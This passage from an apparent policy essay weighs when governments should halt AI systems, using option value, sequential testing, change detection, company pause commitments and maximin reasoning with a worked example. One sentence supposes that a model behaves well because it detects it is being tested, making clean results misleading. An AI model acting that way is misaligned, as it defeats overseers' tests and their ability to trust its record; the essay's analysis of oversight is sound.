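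In the same example, the quasi-option value is 0.45 and the profit from starting now is 1. A manager who compared only those two numbers would invest too early, because waiting also has what Traeger calls the simple option value, which is the value of being able to start next period even without learning anything. Here it is 0.9. The manager should act now only if the expected profit exceeds the sum of the two option values.

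The two measures can also differ for a halt. Suppose that 90 days without AI would cause a loss of 9 units instead of 5, and that a late halt would be useless. If officials cannot expect to learn more, a full halt has an expected loss of 11 and continuing has one of 10, so they should continue. Suspending and testing has an expected loss of 6.45. The quasi-option value is 4.55, the improvement over a full halt. The Dixit-Pindyck value is 3.55, the improvement over continuing, which would be the best choice without the option to suspend and test. The Dixit-Pindyck value is more useful for deciding whether to suspend. Officials who compared only a full halt with continuing would wrongly leave the systems running.

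### When the prospect of learning favours waiting

Building is the irreversible step in the valley, but with AI it may be doing nothing. Fisher and Hanemann (1986) studied the same reversal in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, using polluted lakes where trout may never return if pollution continues past some point. They call failing to act in such cases a sin of omission. A government can lift pollution controls if it later learns that the lake was safe, but if it waits to impose them, they may no longer help.

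Information can be useful on both sides, however. A government that waits may also learn something in time to act on it. Fisher and Hanemann therefore measure the effect of learning on the case for early action as a difference:

value of learning after acting now − value of learning after not acting now

In the worked example, if officials have stopped the systems, the test cuts their expected loss from 7 to 4.83, a gain of 2.17 units. If they have let the systems run, the gain depends on whether a late halt works.

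| Position during the month | Expected loss without the test | Expected loss with the test | Value of learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Systems stopped | 7.00 | 4.83 | 2.17 |
| Systems running, late halt useless | 10.00 | 10.00 | 0 |
| Systems running, late halt works 40% of the time | 10.00 | 6.94 | 3.06 |

If a late halt is useless, a warning changes nothing for officials who have continued. The prospect of learning then adds the full 2.17 units to the case for stopping now, and the irreversibility effect holds. If a late halt works 40% of the time, learning helps officials more if they continued than if they stopped, so it weakens the case for stopping now by 0.89 units. This is because the test mostly saves money for officials who have already stopped, while it gives those who continued a chance to prevent a catastrophe, since they would never have halted without a warning.

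In this example, the prospect of a test reduces the advantage of suspending now from 3 units to 2.11, but suspending is still the better choice. The prospect of a test increases that advantage when a late halt has less than about a 30% chance of working, and reduces it when the chance is higher. Suspending remains better until that chance reaches about 63%, so an official who wants to wait for the test has to believe that a halt in a month would be at least that likely to work.

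Fisher and Hanemann prove that learning must favour early action in what they call a critical period, when officials who fail to act will never find it worth acting later, whatever they learn. They stress that the irreversibility is economic and need not be physical. In the worked example, a halt after a warning is worthwhile only if it has at least a 6% chance of working. If the chance is lower, the present month is critical, even though engineers could still switch many machines off later.

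When the damage becomes irreversible only after a delay, or when it lasts for a limited time and later action can still affect the outcome, Fisher and Hanemann could not establish in general whether the prospect of learning more favors acting early or waiting. Their intuition was that information would usually be worth more to a government that had acted, but they left the question to case studies. The worked example goes against their intuition, but only because its invented numbers make a late halt moderately effective.

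### Sunk costs on the other side

Later economists found more exceptions. Saphores and Carr, in *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, trace the doubts to Larry Epstein's 1980 work, which showed that the effect may disappear without some of Arrow and Fisher's assumptions. Arrow and Fisher's valley was either wholly developed or wholly wild. When people can choose a level of activity, as they do with carbon emissions, they can respond to bad news by cutting back harder later, so expecting to learn more can justify less caution now. The same would be true of a government that could halt AI in a few sectors first and add others if the evidence got worse.

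Charles Kolstad in 1996, and Alistair and David Ulph in 1997, studied pollutants that build up over time, such as greenhouse gases, and found that the effect depends on technical assumptions about people's preferences and how uncertainty resolves. Kolstad also pointed out a second irreversibility. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for a very long time, but the money a country spends on replacing its coal plants can't be recovered either, so holding off on spending it also preserves an option. Pindyck found that greater uncertainty about the future cost of pollution could be a reason to delay such spending.

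Saphores and Carr put both kinds of irreversibility into one model. A government can pay a fixed sum, which it can't recover, to cut emissions permanently. It decides when to pay by watching a stock of pollution that changes randomly. When the randomness is small, one irreversibility favors waiting and the other favors acting early, and the model gives no simple rule. When the randomness is large enough, the government should cut emissions immediately. This is partly because harm in the model grows faster than the stock of pollution, so larger swings raise the average harm. The result would apply to AI only if the possible damage also grew faster than whatever officials were uncertain about.

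A halt also causes losses that can't be recovered. A month without AI means a loss of 1.67 units whether or not the test finds anything. Restarting adds to this loss if firms have cancelled contracts, engineers have left, or hospitals have to check every system again before using it. In the worked example, suspending the systems during testing is better than letting them run as long as restarting adds less than about 2.4 units of loss. Above that, officials should test the systems while they run. The threshold is fairly high, since it exceeds the loss from the month of suspension itself, but some halted activities never resume.

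The option to end a halt early makes a more expensive halt worth starting, because officials will probably not incur its full cost. If there is no restart cost and a late halt works 40% of the time, suspending is better than continuing while testing, as long as the full 90-day halt would cost less than about 12 units. A full halt is better than never halting only up to a cost of 8 units.

### Spreading AI gradually

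Governments can also keep options open by limiting how fast a technology spreads. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, and if it does, a sector that has adopted it may be unable to switch back.

Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one is mildly reassuring. If *μ* is the probability that the technology is the disastrous kind and *λ* is the rate at which the disaster would then arrive, the probability falls over time according to

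d*μ*/d*t* = −*λμ*(1 − *μ*)

Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% probability, *μ*, that there will be a disaster, and assume that it would take 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, *μ* falls to about 8%, and after 40 to about 3%.

A sector should adopt the new technology when the immediate gain is greater than

*μλη* × (loss if a disaster comes and the sector cannot switch back)

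where *η* is the chance that the sector would be trapped. Sectors where a disaster would do the least damage therefore adopt first, and the others follow as *μ* falls. Adoption starts slowly and speeds up once people are fairly sure that the technology is safe.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the old technology grows by 2% a year, half the sectors using the new one would be trapped, and damages range from one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%. Adoption should be slower in the second case partly because a faster-growing technology does more damage when it goes wrong, since they assume that harm rises with capability. Faster growth also puts more of the total benefit in the distant future, so a short delay gives up a smaller share of it.

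Private firms would adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A separate tax for each sector could correct this, but the government would need detailed knowledge of the possible damage. Acemoglu and Lensman also consider a "regulatory sandbox", in which low-damage sectors choose freely and the government bars the rest from using the technology until a set date.

The reason for treating sectors differently also applies to an emergency halt, but the timetable of 40 to 60 years does not, because it is for adoption. A partial halt would do most to preserve later choices in sectors where a failure would be very damaging and where going back to older methods is becoming difficult. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn at the same rate however widely they use the technology, but acknowledge that early use might teach them more. They also say that the numbers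 are hugely uncertain.

### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that society "may need the option to buy time". They said the tools for slowing automated AI development did not yet exist, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown or discuss halting systems already in use.

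A similar investment could make a large-scale halt less urgent. If better controls kept the chance of a successful halt at 80% for another month, the expected loss from continuing while testing in the worked example would fall from 6.94 to 3.34 units, less than the expected loss from suspending. Officials could leave the systems running while they waited for the test result, because they would still be able to act on it.

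In November, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast body of data. Amodei, the company's chief executive, said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that its main purposes were to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" but argues for slowing it down.

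This was a narrow development pause by one company, whose other research continued, but it kept later choices open in two ways. First, protecting the weights before training the model helps keep a later halt possible, because an order to Anthropic would not stop the use of stolen copies. Second, the end date was flexible. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that the company could wait longer if its safety and security progress was unsatisfactory by January. That flexibility meant that what Anthropic learned during the six weeks could change when training began.

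Amodei also announced an experiment. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research that aims to make later models more capable. The essay proposes that the law require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, for significantly more capable models.

In Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, the forecasting group AI Futures Project gives a median estimate that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, a figure it considers slightly too low. Delaying one training run gains little time while the rest of the research continues. The waiting periods gain more if the company keeps to them for as long as AI is rapidly improving AI.

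| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from a model with very uncertain results, and they don't measure the loss to Anthropic. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company can therefore lose a good part of its lead even if the world gains only a few days.

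Critics doubted that the measures were enough. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposed that six more generations of models would bring AI to the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it. Six waits of 14 days would then delay that point by at most 84 days. Häggström wants Anthropic to stop whether or not its competitors do. In a comment on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader asked whether the pause was real. Anthropic might just have finished pretraining some models and be moving on to the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another reader replied that an insider would probably expose such a deception.

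The delay's option value depends on what Anthropic can learn or repair during it. Six weeks may be enough to improve a data centre's security. Lifland thinks that reducing the risk from superintelligent AI to a very low level would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China.

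## Continuing until the evidence reaches a set limit

Officials can also leave the systems running, keep testing them, and decide in advance how much evidence would make them order a halt. Setting that amount is a problem in optimal stopping, the mathematics of when to stop gathering evidence and act. Statisticians have worked on such problems since the Second World War, mostly for factories, clinical trials and the monitoring of machines. In those settings a late answer is usually less useful than an early one but still worth having, whereas a late answer about whether to halt AI may be useless.

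### Why waiting can make sense

If real dangers are rare, most warnings will be false. Suppose officials suspect a danger on 1,000 occasions, each with the 1% risk of the worked example. The danger is real on 10 of them, and the test gives a warning on 9. The systems are safe on the other 990, but the test gives a warning on 99. So 11 out of 12 warnings are false, and a warning raises the risk from 1% to only 8.3%. Officials who halted at every suspicion, without waiting for the test, would order 990 needless halts.

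More testing would help. A second warning would raise the estimated risk to 45%, if the second test doesn't repeat the mistakes of the first. Tests may also improve while officials wait, as engineers learn what to look for. Some dangers may appear only when people use the systems, because they depend on how millions of users, or many AI agents, react to one another.

### Wald's sequential test

QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* traces the basic method to a US Navy problem. To find out which of two projectile designs was better, Navy statisticians would fix the number of test firings in advance, at 1,000 for example, and analyse the results at the end. Captain Garret Schuyler objected that an experienced officer could often see the answer after a few hundred. The economists Milton Friedman and Allen Wallis could not fully solve the problem, so they took it to the statistician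 Abraham Wald.

The solution, which Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, published at the end of the war, is to check the evidence after every observation. For a halt, the tester would calculate the likelihood ratio:

*R* = (probability of the results so far if the danger is real) / (probability of the same results if the systems are safe)

The tester sets an upper boundary *A* and a lower boundary *B*. If *R* reaches *A*, officials halt the systems. If *R* falls to *B*, they conclude that the systems are safe. If *R* is between *A* and *B*, they run another test.

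The boundaries follow from the error rates that officials will tolerate. Let *α* be the chance of halting when the systems are safe, and *β* the chance of clearing them when the danger is real. Then

*A* = (1 − *β*) / *α*  and  *B* = *β* / (1 − *α*)

Every series of results that ends in a halt is at least *A* times as likely if the danger is real as if the systems are safe, so the total probability of a halt is also at least *A* times as high. This probability is 1 − *β* if the danger is real and *α* if the systems are safe, so *A* can be at most (1 − *β*)/*α*. The same reasoning about series that end in clearance gives the corresponding bound on *B*.

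If officials tolerate a 5% chance of each error, *A* is 19 and *B* is 1/19. In the worked example, a warning is nine times as likely when the danger is real, so each warning multiplies *R* by 9 and each clear result divides it by 9. Officials therefore act once warnings outnumber clear results by two, or the reverse, which takes 2.4 tests on average.

They would then be wrong only 1.2% of the time, because *R* jumps from 9 to 81 and overshoots the boundary. QuantEcon also found error rates below their targets in a simulation with different data, where targets of 5% and 10% produced actual rates of 1.2% and 2.2%. A majority vote of three tests would also meet the 5% target, but with an error rate of 2.8%.

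Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. Their proof requires independent observations from an unchanging source. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues, 2025) reports that Tze Leung Lai extended the result in 1981 to observations that depend on one another, for which the test is close to the best possible when the tolerated error rates are very small and the evidence builds up at a steady average rate.

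Repeated tests of one AI model may not meet even that looser condition. If a model behaves well because it detects that it is being tested, ten clean results may be hardly more informative than one, and multiplying the ratios would make officials far too confident.

Wald's formulas also leave the choice of error rates to the user. Setting both rates at 5% treats the two errors as equally serious, but in the worked example a needless halt causes a loss of 5 units, while a timely halt prevents an average loss of 800 if the danger is real. A likelihood ratio of 19 raises a 1% risk to 16%, more than 25 times the halt threshold of 0.625%. Officials can avoid this mismatch by calculating the boundaries from a prior probability and the losses. QuantEcon's *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald’s Problem* explains that the best rule is still a test of Wald's kind.

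### Detecting a change as it happens

In Wald's problem, the danger is either present from the start or absent throughout. But a safe AI system could become dangerous at any time, such as after an update or when a company connects it to something new. Officials who monitor it want to notice the change soon after it happens, without constantly raising false alarms. Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection.

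Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, trace the subject to factory quality control. Walter Shewhart's control charts raised an alarm when a single measurement fell outside set limits. This works for large faults but can be very slow for small ones, because each measurement counts only on its own. In the 1950s E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence instead, in a method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. After each observation the inspector updates a score:

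new score = max(0, old score + log of the likelihood ratio for the latest observation)

The score can't fall below zero, so a long run of good results does not hide a later change. An alarm goes off when the score reaches a chosen limit.

In the test from the worked example, a warning adds one point and a clear result subtracts one. If the alarm limit is one point, a safe system causes a false alarm every 10 tests on average, and officials notice a real change after 1.1 tests. At two points, false alarms come once in 110 tests and detection takes 2.3 tests. At three points, false alarms come once in 1,020 tests and detection takes 3.6. Each extra point makes false alarms about ten times rarer and adds a little over one test to the delay, which is more than a month if the test is monthly.

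Albert Shiryaev, a Soviet mathematician, approached the problem through probabilities. Suppose there is a fixed chance *ρ* of the change happening in each period. If *p* is the current probability that it has already happened, then before the next observation that probability rises to

*q* = *p* + (1 − *p*)*ρ*

After an observation with likelihood ratio *ℓ*, it becomes

*qℓ* / (*qℓ* + 1 − *q*)

Shiryaev proved that the best rule is to raise the alarm when this probability reaches a fixed level. If the level is 99%, at most 1% of alarms are false.

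Veeravalli and Banerjee simulated this rule for a measurement whose average shifts by one standard deviation, which is a fairly large change. When 12% of alarms were false, detection took about 7 observations. Cutting false alarms to 0.06% lengthened the delay to almost 19. In general, for a small false-alarm rate *α*, the average delay is roughly

|ln *α*| / (*D* + |ln(1 − *ρ*)|)

where *D* measures how different the observations look before and after the change. In the simulation, each tenfold cut in false alarms took about four and a half more observations. Faint changes take much longer. In another of their examples the average shifted by only a tenth of a standard deviation, and the rule needed around 500 observations to detect it.

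Suppose officials took one such measurement a day, and the chance of a successful halt fell steadily from 80% to 40% over a month, as in the worked example. The stricter rule would delay a halt by nearly 12 days and reduce its chance of success by almost 16 percentage points. If the danger is real, that adds about 155 units to the expected loss, which is as much as 31 needless halts and far more than the expected loss from an alarm that is wrong 12% of the time.

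Shiryaev's rule requires probabilities for when the change will occur. Gary Lorden, an American statistician, removed that requirement in 1971. His criterion limits how often false alarms occur on average, then minimises the worst-case delay over every possible time for the change and every possible run of earlier observations. Page had designed CUSUM to be easy to use and had not proved it optimal. Lorden showed that it is nearly optimal by this criterion when false alarms are rare, and George Moustakides later proved that it is exactly optimal. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) notes that much of Lorden's early work on change detection came from collaborations with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

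That result is attractive for AI because few people would claim to know when a danger will begin. But in their basic forms, both methods assume that the inspector knows what observations look like after the change. A factory can learn this from records of its faulty machines, but nobody has comparable records of AI systems heading for a catastrophe, so officials would have to guess which measurements would change and by how much.

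### Demanding less evidence as the deadline approaches

Wald's boundaries stay fixed however long the test goes on, which makes sense if the tester can continue indefinitely. If the recovery window can close, the tester needs a different rule. Frazier and Yu's *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines* studies how a person should decide between two hypotheses when time may run out. They were interested in how people and animals make quick judgements, but the mathematics applies more generally.

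In Frazier and Yu's model, a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, and each unit of time adds a small penalty. The penalty for missing the deadline is at least half that for a wrong answer. The deadline can be a known date or a random one, as long as the decision-maker knows how likely each date is. Frazier and Yu proved that the range of beliefs in which it is worth gathering more evidence can only shrink over time, and that it eventually disappears if the deadline is sure to come. The decision-maker should therefore act on weaker evidence as the deadline approaches.

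A test is useful only if its result could change the decision, alone or together with later results. Even someone who is fairly sure may change their mind when many tests remain, but the last test can change the decision only if the two options are already close.

The worked example shows this if we change it so that a halt keeps its 80% chance of working until the window closes on a known date. Officials can run a fixed number of tests before then, and waiting does no harm in the meantime.

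| Tests still to come before the window shuts | No need to halt if the risk is below | Halt at once if the risk is above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.0009% | 82% |
| 2 | 0.008% | 34% |
| 1 | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| 0 | 0.625% | 0.625% |

With no tests left, officials compare the risk with the ordinary halt threshold of 0.625%. With one test left, a clear result would divide the odds of danger by nine. If the risk is above 5.4%, it would still exceed the threshold after a clear result, so officials have no reason to wait for the test before halting. If the risk is below 0.07%, even a warning would not justify a halt.

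The right response to the same evidence therefore depends on the date. Officials who have seen one warning believe the risk is 8.3%. They should keep testing if two tests remain, but halt if only one does.

An uncertain deadline strengthens the case for acting early. In Frazier and Yu's simulations, the boundaries began to close in sooner when the deadline was less certain, because it might arrive before the next observation. The same is true in the original worked example, where a late halt that works 40% of the time is like one that works 80% of the time if the window is still open, with an even chance that the window has shut unnoticed during the month. Officials should then halt at once if the risk is above 1.01%, compared with 5.4% if they were sure the window would stay open for one more test.

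The threshold for halting can also rise over time. The falling boundary rests on the assumption that acting just before the deadline is as effective as acting early. In the worked example, a late halt is less likely to work, so the threshold rises slightly, from 1.01% to 1.25% a month later, after the test. Officials should therefore lower their standard of evidence when they are running out of useful tests and a halt would still work, not merely because time has passed.

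The proof also requires that the chance of the deadline arriving soon never fall as time passes. This condition could fail for AI. Suppose the main threat to a halt is that a company may publish a model's weights next week. If the company decides against it, a halt may remain possible for years, and officials can go back to demanding stronger evidence.

### The worked example

With the original numbers, waiting for the test (6.94 units) is slightly better than halting at once (7 units). The 1,000 imagined occasions show why the two are so close.

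| Over 1,000 occasions | Halt at once | Continue, and halt after a warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Needless halts | 990 | 99 |
| Halts when the danger is real | 10 | 9 |
| Catastrophes prevented, on average | 8 | 3.6 |
| Cost of the halts | 5,000 units | 540 units |
| Loss from the remaining catastrophes | 2,000 units | 6,400 units |
| Total | 7,000 units | 6,940 units |

Waiting avoids 891 needless halts but allows 4.4 more catastrophes. Some people would reject that trade even though the totals are almost equal, which is one reason for the rules that focus on the worst outcome.

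Small changes to the inputs reverse the result. Waiting is better only if the late halt works more than about 39% of the time, and the example assumes 40%. The test also has to catch at least 88.5% of real dangers and give a false warning in no more than about 11% of safe cases. If the risk is 1.1% instead of 1%, officials should halt at once. Nobody could estimate these quantities for real AI systems precisely enough to settle such a close comparison.

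The case for waiting becomes much stronger when the halt itself causes a large loss. If that loss is 10 units, waiting for the test has a total expected loss of 7.48, compared with 12 for halting at once and 10 for never halting. If the halt causes a loss of 20 units, the figures are 8.56, 22 and 10. Officials should hardly ever order a halt that causes a very large loss on a 1% risk, but they could reasonably order one after a warning.

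Better tests strengthen the case for continuing only modestly. A perfect test in a month's time would reduce the expected loss from 6.94 to 6.05 units. Almost all of the remaining loss comes from late halts that fail, which no test can prevent.

### Learning about harm from use

These calculations assume that the test will happen regardless of who is using the systems. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) asks what changes if people can discover harm only by using AI. He is responding to Acemoglu and Lensman, who assume that learning does not depend on use.

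There are two periods. Using AI brings a benefit *b* in each, and if AI is harmful it also does damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. Officials start with a probability *μ* that it is harmful. The more widely people use AI in the first period, the more likely officials are to discover any harm before the second, and full use reveals it for certain. If adoption is reversible, officials can then withdraw AI. With *δ* as the value of next period's benefits relative to today's, full adoption has an expected value of

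*b* − *μd* + *δ*(1 − *μ*)*b*

The first two terms are the expected gain or loss in the first period. The last is the benefit of continuing in the second period if AI turns out to be safe.

Take a benefit of 1, damage of 4 and a *δ* of 0.9. If officials could learn nothing, they should adopt AI only when the chance of harm is below 25%. Because they learn from use, they should adopt it at any chance below 39%, accepting an expected loss in the first period in order to find out. (The formula printed in Gans's January 2024 draft gives a higher limit because of a sign error. The 39% follows from the expected value above.)

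With the same numbers, if officials can't withdraw the technology after discovering harm, full adoption is right only when the chance of harm is below 15%. At 25%, where the expected benefit and damage are equal, officials should adopt AI in half of its possible uses. This gives them some chance of discovering any harm while limiting how much adoption they can't reverse.

Gans compares how the prospect of learning changes the best rate of adoption in the first period for optimistic officials, who expect the benefit to exceed the damage, and for pessimistic ones, who expect the reverse.

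| How people learn about harm | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By using AI | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists may adopt faster |
| In the laboratory, as time passes | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists make no change |

Suspending the systems for testing, the best choice in the worked example so far, makes sense only if the test works while they are switched off, which depends on the danger. Gans argues that laboratory tests work well when a process behaves the same way outside the laboratory, as with many physical products, and less well when the effects depend on how people respond. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short trial and still change behaviour once everyone uses it. By the same reasoning, engineers could look for a hidden fault in one model while the public service is switched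 off, but might not be able to reproduce a failure that arises among millions of interacting agents.

The model is much less persuasive for catastrophes. Gans mainly has in mind lost jobs, misinformation and cybersecurity threats, and in the reversible case the damage stops when officials withdraw AI. The damage from a catastrophe might continue after withdrawal. Using AI could also reveal the danger by causing a catastrophe that leaves nobody able to apply the lesson. Learning from use supports waiting only if smaller failures are likely to come first, early enough for officials to act on them.

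### Tripwires and company commitments

A tripwire is an observation, fixed in advance, that triggers a halt. In Wald's terms, it is an upper boundary. Writing it down before seeing the evidence helps because officials under pressure to keep a profitable system running may otherwise raise their standard of proof each time the evidence gets worse. An incident listed in the *AI Kill Switch Act* would permit a shutdown order but not require one, so it is not a tripwire in this sense.

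AI companies have used a related approach, the if-then commitment. If a model reaches a certain capability, the company must have certain protections in place or stop. These commitments have mostly been about pausing development or releasing a new model, not halting systems across the economy.

Anthropic's commitment was among the most explicit. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the original 2023 policy as a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to pause training "if our AI scaling outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures".

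Anthropic (2026) replaced that policy on February 24. Firstpost reported that the company would no longer keep its commitment to pause, and that it blamed stronger competition and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, explains the change more fully, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. The policy now separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says the company "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. It also makes some further commitments that depend on competitors doing the same.

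thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word. Anthropic's argument about competitors may still be right, but a stopping rule offers little protection if the organisation it restrains can rewrite it when stopping becomes expensive. A government could do the same with its own tripwires.

The July policy also shows how hard it is to specify the observation. It still lists capability thresholds, one of which can be met in two ways. AI could become able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress could run at twice the fastest pace seen over at least three earlier model generations, with automated research as a plausible cause. But Anthropic says it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations would show that a model had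 passed a threshold. People therefore still have to judge whether the trigger has occurred, which a tripwire was supposed to make unnecessary.

Even a precise tripwire can trigger too late. Suppose officials in the worked example halt only after two monthly warnings in a row, and the chance that a halt works falls to 20% by the second month. Requiring the second warning would cut the chance of halting a safe system from 10% to 1%. But the expected loss would be 8.47 units, worse than halting after one warning or halting at once. Officials would be much surer that the danger is real after the second warning, but a halt would by then be much less likely to work.

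Delays between the observation and the order have the same effect. If the chance that a halt succeeds falls steadily from 80% to 40% over a month, the 15 days that the House bill allows for reporting an incident reduce it by 20 percentage points, which adds 200 units to the expected loss if the danger is real. Officials therefore need to set a tripwire by working backwards from the last date when a halt would probably work, allowing time to report the evidence, confirm it and carry out the order. A doubling in the pace of AI progress would be a late signal if Anthropic had to wait for the data to confirm it. Anthropic's policy partly allows for this by also counting a doubling that the company expects.

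Officials can instead require evidence of safety by a certain date. A late or inconclusive test is then a reason to stop, whereas with an ordinary tripwire the systems keep running until somebody finds proof of danger. Anthropic recommends roughly this approach for the industry, in which developers would have to make a strong argument that their systems are safe once those systems cross a threshold. The company concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument, and would prefer third parties to judge them.

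## Acting on the worst case

A rule that keeps AI systems off until someone shows they are safe is a form of the precautionary principle, the idea that officials should guard against a serious danger before anyone has proved it exists. Some philosophers and risk analysts go further and argue that officials should act to avoid a catastrophic enough outcome whatever its probability. If they are right, officials can order a halt without settling whether the risk from AI is 1% or some other figure. The main difficulty is that a halt also has a worst case.

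### Weak and strong precaution

Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, separates weak versions of the precautionary principle from strong ones. Governments adopted a weak version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, agreeing that where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", a "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Officials can still compare costs and benefits under this version, so in the worked example they would make the same choice as they would by expected loss.

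The United Nations had already endorsed a much stronger rule in its 1982 World Charter for Nature, which says that where "potential adverse effects are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed". At the 1998 Wingspread meeting, environmentalists called for precautions even without scientific proof of cause and effect, and said that whoever proposes an activity "should bear the burden of proof".

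If governments applied the strong version to AI, they would stop any system suspected of heading for a catastrophe, and companies would have to prove it safe before restarting it. How long that took would depend on the standard of proof, and if officials insisted on certainty, no number of tests would be enough. In the worked example, a clear test result lowers the risk from 1% to 0.11%. A second lowers it to 0.012% and a third to 0.0014%, provided the tests don't share the same blind spots. Officials who wanted the risk below one in 10,000 would need three clear results, or about three months of monthly tests.

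### Maximin and Rawls's three conditions

The most careful philosophical defence of strong precaution relies on maximin, the rule that picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The American philosopher John Rawls used maximin in his theory of justice but thought that it made sense only in special circumstances. In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), Stephen Gardiner turned those circumstances into a test of when to take precautions. As Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, sets them out, there are three conditions:

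- Nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes.
- The decision-maker cares little about anything to be gained beyond what maximin guarantees.
- The other options could lead to outcomes that the decision-maker can hardly accept.

Gardiner gives the example of a choice between two gambles. In the first, you either receive $100 or get shot. In the second, you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, it seems foolish to risk being shot for an extra $50.

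In the worked example, maximin leads officials to order the full halt.

| Choice | Average loss if the systems are safe | Average loss if the danger is real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full halt now | 5 | 205 |
| Suspend, test, restart if the result is clear | 2 | 285 |
| Continue, test, halt after a warning | 0.5 | 645 |
| Never halt | 0 | 1,000 |

Only the right-hand column matters under maximin, and 205 is the smallest number in it. Suspending the systems for a test had a lower expected loss because it usually leads to a smaller loss, but that doesn't count under maximin. If the danger is real, the test can only change the outcome by clearing a dangerous system by mistake, which it sometimes will.

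Officials following maximin would make the same choice even if the risk were one in a billion. They would also prefer the halt to never halting as long as the halt cost less than 800 units, or eight years of world output.

The result also depends on how officials describe the outcomes. The figure of 205 is an average of halts that work and halts that fail. If officials count a failed halt as a separate outcome, the worst case of halting is 1,005 units, which is the catastrophe plus the 5 units lost by halting. The worst case of never halting is 1,000, so maximin would favor not halting. Maximin favors halting only if officials use the estimate that a halt works 80% of the time but ignore the estimate that the danger is 1%.

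### Whether the conditions hold for AI

AI easily meets the condition about unacceptable outcomes if the catastrophe is anything like human extinction. It is less clear whether AI meets the condition about probabilities. Sunstein asks whether the chance of horrific harm from AI in the next 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and doubts that anyone has a basis for answering. But he thinks complete ignorance is rare, because people can often agree on a range.

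Officials may need only a range of risk estimates. Expected loss would justify a halt if everyone agreed that the risk was above the halt threshold of 0.625%, and would not if everyone agreed that it was below. Maximin can affect the decision only when the range includes the threshold.

Most of the disagreement is about the gains. Gardiner argues that climate change meets this condition because the world economy could manage the large cost of cutting emissions. Sunstein replies that the cuts would raise energy prices and push people into poverty, harms that nobody should care "very little" about. He adds that removing the worst case from AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in wealth, health and safety.

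How much is lost depends on the measure. A 90-day halt postpones most of the gains, with a loss of 5 units, so a government might reasonably treat the loss as small compared with a catastrophe of 1,000. A permanent ban on more advanced AI would give up whatever growth and medical progress such systems could bring, and a person dying of a disease that AI might help to cure would not consider that loss small.

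Some people reply that a ban gives up nothing, since advanced AI would kill everyone before anyone enjoyed the benefits. This reply meets the condition about gains but not the one about probabilities. If they are sure that the technology is fatal, they are assigning that outcome a probability close to 100% and don't need maximin. If they have no idea of the odds, they can't rule out that the gains are real.

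Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, describes a dilemma for maximin. If the rule applies only when little else is at stake, it offers no guidance on most real policies. If it applies more widely, officials have to ignore downsides that they ought to count.

Sunstein proposes a compromise between the two that still needs no probabilities. Officials should ask how much worse the worst case is under one option than under the other, and how much they would lose by following maximin. Suppose one option could bring anything from −5 to 10 and another anything from −6 to 15. Maximin favours the first, which is sensible only if the difference between −5 and −6 matters a great deal, for instance because someone would die.

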